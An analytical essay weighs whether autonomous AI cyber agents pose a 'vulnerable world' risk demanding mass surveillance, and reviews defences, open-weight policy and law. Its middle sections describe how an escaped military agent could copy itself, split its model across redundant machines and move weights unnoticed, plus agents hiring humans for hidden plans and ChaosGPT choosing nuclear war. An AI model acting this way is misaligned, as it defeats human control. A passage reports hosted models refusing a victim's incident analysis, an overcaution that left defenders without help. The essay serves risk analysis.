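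NotPetya is a useful benchmark because it spread by itself and did far more damage than almost any other malware. American and British officials attributed it to Russian military intelligence. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from there to companies around the world, including some in Russia. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) puts the combined cost of NotPetya and WannaCry at more than $14 billion, and stresses that both programs were only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt to what they found.

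An agent that could adapt might do much more damage. But reaching Bostrom's economic threshold would take about 5,000 attacks as costly as NotPetya every year for over a decade. The victims would have to go all that time without improving their defences, and most would presumably start relying less on networked computers long before then, even if that was less convenient.

There is now some evidence about what AI agents add in practice. In November, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warned of attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", which are harnesses built for testing an organization's own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen such attacks rise markedly since September. Attackers combined the frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The most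 prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly involved in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security companies were tracking the same increase.

The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. But the NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, the agents' tools were ones a typical attacker could already get, and good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks also generate a lot of conspicuous activity, so defenders can detect them easily, though the NCSC warned that later versions may be stealthier. David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because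 automatic defences are not yet reliable enough.

This account fits the ordinary-malware view better than the comparison with easy nukes. People were directing the attacks, and the NCSC described break-ins at individual organizations, not the collapse of essential services. But the evidence covers only about three months, and the noise that exposes these agents may matter less to an attacker who wants to cause destruction and doesn't mind being noticed.

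Experts nonetheless expect much worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 specialists estimated the severity of 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers. On average, the panel gave weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

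"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is less than a thousandth of Bostrom's threshold, and $100 billion is about ten times the losses from NotPetya. The risk category also includes biological weapons and lethal drones. The panel gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe despite precautions, which suggests that the panel was very pessimistic or that the bar for catastrophe was fairly low. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take AI-assisted attacks seriously, but it doesn't provide the missing estimate of harm per release.

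### Dubber and Lazar on military agents

Dubber and Lazar reach a more alarming conclusion by considering a different kind of releaser, the state. They are concerned with military AI cyber agents, which would plan and carry out attacks without human direction. In mid-2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one, but they found that specialized AI tools could already handle every stage of an attack except the last, in which attackers decide what to do with the access they have gained. They thought combining these tools was mainly an engineering problem.

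States would build such agents to attack the targets where the damage would be greatest. They can coerce another country by threatening to cut off its electricity, fuel or water, and Dubber and Lazar note that several states already use cyber weapons this way. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want a "dead hand", an agent that retaliates without human direction if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from the internet. Governments could deploy agents before testing them properly because they fear that rivals will deploy theirs first.

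An agent that escaped a government's control could do more harm than a rogue tank or drone, which soon runs out of fuel or ammunition. Dubber and Lazar suppose that the agent would copy itself to other networks and split its model across many machines, with duplicates of each part so that it could replace any that defenders removed. They concede that running a model across distant machines is slow, but expect engineers to solve this within a few years.

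They answer critics who think autonomous systems are too fragile by arguing that computer networks are much easier to interpret than a battlefield, because data travels in standard, labeled formats. They point to several thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left a company's network without timely detection, in response to those who expect defenders to notice large model files being moved. They also think an international ban would fail because states can hide such weapons easily and can't prove that they have none without revealing the flaws they exploit.

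The argument gives a good reason to expect each release to do more harm than a criminal's would, because a criminal wants victims who can still pay, while a military planner may want a lasting power outage. It is less convincing about the size of the disaster, since Dubber and Lazar describe how an agent could survive but do not estimate how many people it would kill. At the lower end of the definition of catastrophe they adopt is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people. It would take more than 5,000 disasters of that size to reach 1.2 billion deaths.

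A state that deploys such an agent for deterrence also has an ordinary strategic motive. That makes the danger more like a Type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors have reasons to take terrible risks, than like easy nukes. But it could become a Type-1 vulnerability if the agent leaked. Dubber and Lazar think someone could rebuild a military agent from its model weights alone. Anyone with a copy could then use the results of research the state had paid for. The leak of the American hacking tool that made NotPetya so destructive shows that this concern is realistic.

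### From cyberattacks to devastation

Damaged computers would cause mass death or a years-long economic collapse only through some further effect, most directly the loss of services that keep people alive. The NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the UK could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. But an attack on infrastructure need not be a disaster. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the operators restored it within hours, largely by sending staff to switch the equipment back on by hand.

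To kill on the scale Bostrom has in mind, an agent would have to keep power and water off for months in many countries at once. It would probably have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as large transformers. It would also have to stop people from running the systems by hand. Power companies use different equipment and settings, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. A capable agent could study each system separately, but this is slower than exploiting one shared flaw and gives defenders more time to react.

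An agent could also hire people to do physical work. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a website where AI agents can already do this. Hu and Fangting describe a possible "criminal mastermind" that divides a crime into small jobs, so that none of the people it hires understands the whole plan. In principle, such an agent could arrange sabotage or have a pathogen made, but it would face many of the obstacles that have stopped terrorists. It would also have to supervise workers who don't know what they are making.

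The remaining possibility is war, which requires the least from the agent. If an agent disabled a nuclear power's early-warning systems or electricity grid during a crisis, that government might blame a rival and retaliate. Even a single hobbyist's agent could cause deaths this way, because states would supply the weapons. ChaosGPT, though incompetent, also chose nuclear war as the easiest way to destroy humanity. Since one release could be enough, the risk would depend less on how many people are willing to release agents than on whether governments can find out in time who was responsible.

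## Whether defence requires surveillance, closed models or neither

Stopping someone from launching a dangerous agent, or finding out afterwards who did, requires some monitoring. For easy nukes, Bostrom thought that governments would have to watch nearly everyone. He calls the world *stabilized* against a vulnerability once it has changed enough to keep that vulnerability from leading to catastrophe. He considers four ways to stabilize it: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and strong global governance.

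### Why Bostrom rejects the milder routes

Halting technological development altogether would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and thinks it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. Even a month's delay could matter if a defence is on its way, but delay does not solve the problem if attack remains easier than defence indefinitely.

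Controlling materials works only when an ingredient is scarce, which rules it out for easy nukes.

Changing motives looks even less promising. Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent assumes a log-uniform distribution, in which each tenfold step has the same probability. For example, if a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, the number it lets them kill is about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

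Suppose that the number of attackers needed for devastation is equally likely to lie anywhere across *K* powers of ten. Dividing the residual by *F* then changes the outcome in roughly this share of cases:

log₁₀(*F*) / *K*.

When *K* is six, changing the outcome in half of the cases would take a thousandfold reduction.

Bostrom's examples show why halving the number of attackers achieves so little. Suppose 8,000 people would act and all would succeed. Killing 15 per cent of humanity would take about 1,200 of them if each killed a million people, 120 if each killed ten million, and 12 if each killed a hundred million. Cutting the number of attackers to 4,000 would still leave more than enough in every case, and cutting it to 800 would let civilization avoid devastation only in the first.

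The same arithmetic applies to any partial defence, because blocking half of all attacks has the same effect as halving the number of attackers. A defence has to stop at least 99 per cent of attacks to make a large difference. This is a strong argument for near-perfect prevention, but it doesn't show that the police have to provide it.

Changing people's motives is somewhat more useful against AI agents than against easy nukes, because fines and prosecutions could discourage the curious, careless or greedy people who might release an agent.

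### The High-tech Panopticon

If punishment does not deter an attacker, the police have to notice the attack while it is still being prepared. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" illustrates how far this could go. Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, which Bostrom gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI programs analyse the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an official can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only in places that have their own sensors.

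Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For today's population, $140 each comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an example of an affordable price, not an estimate of the tags' actual cost. He thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

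Policing in most countries would not be enough. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody else. Bostrom therefore thinks the world would also need a way to make every state comply. He doubts that governments could wait for a clear threat, because a surveillance system would take years to build and they might have only days of warning. They could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he acknowledges that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

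Bostrom claims that only policing and governance of the Panopticon's strength could protect civilization against dangerous inventions in general, including ones nobody has foreseen. He does not say that governments should build it, and he leaves open whether the protection would be worth the risk of tyranny. Hanson's advice to look as hard for reasons against stronger government as for reasons in favour applies here. For particular technologies, Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking laboratory equipment and checking the backgrounds of people who work with pathogens.

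### Watching machines instead of people

According to Bostrom, the usefulness of surveillance depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether the police can tell them apart from activity that should remain legal. By these standards, surveillance of people would work badly against AI agents, because launching an agent takes minutes and looks like any other typing, and many people launch harmless ones for work.

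Bostrom points out that the Panopticon's officials would not need to break encryption, since they could see everybody's screen. They might well catch someone typing an order to destroy a city. But the tag worn by the agent's owner would not record what the agent later did on a server abroad. If an agent escaped on its own initiative, there would be no launch for anyone's tag to record.

Monitoring computers is more promising than monitoring people. An agent needs a computer and a network connection for as long as it runs, and if it spreads by hacking, it also needs vulnerable machines. Defenders can act on all three without filming anyone.

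Patching comes closest to the near-perfect prevention that Bostrom's arithmetic requires, because the same patch blocks criminals, vandals and escaped agents. But a patch doesn't protect machines that haven't installed it, and it doesn't stop attacks that use weak passwords or phishing emails.

**Device security** has to begin with the manufacturer, because few people maintain a television box. Since April 2024, British law has banned the universal default passwords that Mirai exploited from new consumer devices. Manufacturers must also state how long they will provide security updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to provide those updates, but most of it applies only from December 2027. Neither law secures the devices already in people's homes, and both are hard to enforce against obscure foreign brands.

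Hosting companies can check who their customers are and switch off a suspicious machine. A government could require every rented processor to have a named person or company responsible for it. The host would then suspend the machine if that party died or stopped responding, which would stop abandoned agents. This fails if the agent uses a stolen identity or finds a host that doesn't check its customers. It also fails if the agent doesn't rent its hardware, and Air and colleagues expect containment to become much harder as capable models move onto cheaper hardware.

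Detecting large transfers works best against large models, such as the 119-gigabyte one in Air and colleagues' tests. At four bits per parameter, the model that Zhou and Freeman ran on television boxes would be about 13 gigabytes, roughly the size of several hours of high-definition video. If 15 boxes split the model, each would download less than a gigabyte, which no internet provider would find unusual.

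All four controls are weak against a small model on household devices, because the devices rarely receive patches, no hosting company is involved, and the transfers look ordinary. Internet providers could disconnect homes whose devices were obviously attacking others, but finding a quiet agent might mean inspecting the traffic of millions of innocent households. That would also be mass surveillance, though of devices rather than people. For now, the small models that fit on such hardware are not good enough at attacking other machines to make such inspection necessary.

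### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

Developers could also keep capable models off such devices by not publishing the weights, at least until defences improve. Withholding weights is a form of differential technological development, but it delays only people who can't get a similar model elsewhere. Commey (2026) builds a mathematical model around this point in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

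A state or a large criminal group may be able to steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A small hospital trying to defend its network often can't. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of *λ* per year, so that the chance of still having none after *t* years is

e^(−*λt*).

In Commey's main example, *λ* is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait an average of about 1.05 and 1.43 years, respectively, for a substitute. After one year without publication, attackers have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute, and defenders a 50 per cent chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it would have added more to the defenders' expected capability. Withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders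 do.

A third group, opportunistic attackers, have hardly any other way to get such a model, so they gain almost its full benefit from publication. A lone person who wants to cause mass destruction probably belongs to this group, since such people seldom have a state's resources. The argument that withholding a model mainly hurts defenders is therefore weakest for the attackers who matter most to the "easy nukes" argument.

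Commey scores four policies on their overall effect on society, and a higher (less negative) score is better. The last column covers 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Score in the main example | How often it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access, without publication | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
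| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access is best almost as often as publication with safeguards (32.3 against 33.4 per cent). Controlled access also does much better when opportunistic misuse is severe.

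The main example assumes that safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, even though skilled users can remove them. That seems optimistic, because people now publish versions without safeguards within about a week of a model's release, and an opportunist only has to download one.

Giving defenders the model first helps only if they finish their protection before the model becomes public and before attackers find a substitute. Commey derives the chance of this for a typical defender. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of *μ* per year and the head start lasts *τ* years, it is

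*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)),

where *λ* is the attackers' rate. In the main example *μ* is 2.5, so a typical deployment takes about five months. A one-year head start would then succeed about 70 per cent of the time. A head start of two weeks, which is how long Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, would succeed only about 9 per cent of the time.

Commey stresses that the model's numbers are illustrative and that nobody has measured most of them. The model can show what evidence a decision requires, but not whether publication is safe. The analyst has to supply a figure for the harm from an irreversible disaster, and if even one release in a thousand killed a billion people, that harm would outweigh everything else.

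### How open models help defenders

The best recent example of an open model helping defenders is the response to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Commey, the company's security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but they refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 running on its own computers, which also kept sensitive evidence in-house.

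Although the safeguards hindered the victim during an emergency, this doesn't show that the public needs access to every capable model. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready for such emergencies. A developer could also give verified security teams a less restricted version of its model. These arrangements would suit large organizations better than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program and has nobody to vouch for them.

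### Tiered openness

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers decide how widely to share each model according to how safe they can show it to be. Most models would remain open. Above certain danger thresholds, only verified researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to share in any of these ways.

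Each developer currently applies its own standard. Writing in Transformer, the same researchers describe how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 and trained a version for malicious tasks to see how dangerous the model could become. OpenAI concluded that this version was no more dangerous than existing models and released gpt-oss. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

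Tiered access would let researchers keep many of the benefits of openness, but it depends on every leading developer taking part. If one company publishes a model that the others would restrict, anyone can use it. A verified researcher could also leak the weights, as happened with Llama in 2023. Once the weights are public, licence terms do little to control how people use them. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence forbade it.

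They also recommend more research on safeguards that survive tampering and on removing dangerous knowledge from a model before publication. Both methods would make open models safer without requiring anyone to monitor users, but neither is reliable yet.

### What the law covers

The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists models that copy themselves among the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce these risks, and the Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to these models. The Act also covers developers outside the EU who make a model available there, for example by posting it on Hugging Face.

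De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that rules designed for hosted models work poorly for open ones, because a developer can't monitor people who run a model themselves. Rules about guarding unpublished weights also become irrelevant once the weights are published. De Gregorio would rather control specific dangerous abilities, such as reliably producing working attacks on critical flaws, than restrict whole models. This may be difficult, because defenders use much the same ability to find and test flaws before repairing them.

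California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model evades its developer's or user's control in a way that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far below Bostrom's, so the law would apply long before civilization was in danger. But it regulates only companies that train advanced models, so it doesn't cover hobbyists who download them.

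National laws have limited reach. Commey notes that Chinese rules for public AI services give the government no way to recall copies of a Chinese model held abroad. American controls on chip exports may slow the training of future models, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. As of July 2026, the Chinese and American governments were both promoting open-weight models.

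Older laws already cover many people who might release an agent. Robert Morris was convicted in 1990 for releasing his worm. An appeal court ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to enter computers without permission, not that he intended the damage. The same reasoning could apply to someone who launches an agent to break into computers out of curiosity. It would be harder to prosecute someone whose agent rented its own server and did nothing illegal until years later.

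### Why companies dropped replication as a trigger

Air and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat self-replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) confirms this for Anthropic and explains the change. The company had adopted its original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. In October 2024 it replaced the threshold with a checkpoint, because it had come to believe that replication at the level it first considered did not require the stricter standard. The checkpoint still called for more tests and faster preparation of safeguards.

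The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds, which cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Replication is not among them, as Air and colleagues say, but its removal was part of a broader change. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and stopped setting fixed lists of safeguards for future capabilities. The threshold for misaligned AI partly overlaps with replication, since it concerns models that can act autonomously and deceptively, but it focuses on sabotage rather than copying.

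Restoring the two companies' replication triggers would do little to prevent deliberate release, because the triggers apply only to each company's own models. Someone who wants an agent beyond anyone's control would download another developer's model. Stronger safeguards at the leading companies matter more for preventing escape and theft of the weights.

Anthropic also says it can't commit by itself to its recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, but the underlying problem is real, and Bostrom thinks problems of this kind require global governance.

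### Whether the case for mass surveillance survives

Bostrom's argument for watching everyone fails for current AI agents. Nobody could control the materials for easy nukes or interrupt an explosion, so the police would have to stop the person first. Defenders against AI agents can fix the weaknesses agents exploit, switch off the computers they run on, and interrupt their work after it has started. Worldwide camera surveillance would restrict freedom far more than these measures and would miss most of what an agent does. Some monitoring is still necessary, but hosting companies and network owners can do most of it on their own equipment.

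Bostrom's argument for global governance holds up better. One developer's decision to publish a model affects every country, and no government can reverse it. An agreement would have to bind the few states where leading developers are based, and through them perhaps a few dozen companies. That is much easier than monitoring eight billion people, but still hard. Bostrom points out that decades of negotiation between nuclear powers produced only limited disarmament, even though they all accepted that the danger was real.

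His argument about timing also applies, because open models follow closed ones within months, while replacing insecure devices takes years. Governments that wait for a disaster before they require secure devices and accountable hosting will be too late to defend against the models already in circulation.

The case for mass surveillance would be much stronger if a small model on a home computer could quickly do as much harm as destroying a city. By then many people would have copies, which hosting companies could not shut down, and limits on publication would come too late. Even so, governments should first protect what such an agent would have to attack or use, such as power grids, water systems and companies that sell synthetic DNA. Mass surveillance would be worth considering only if these could not be made safe in time.
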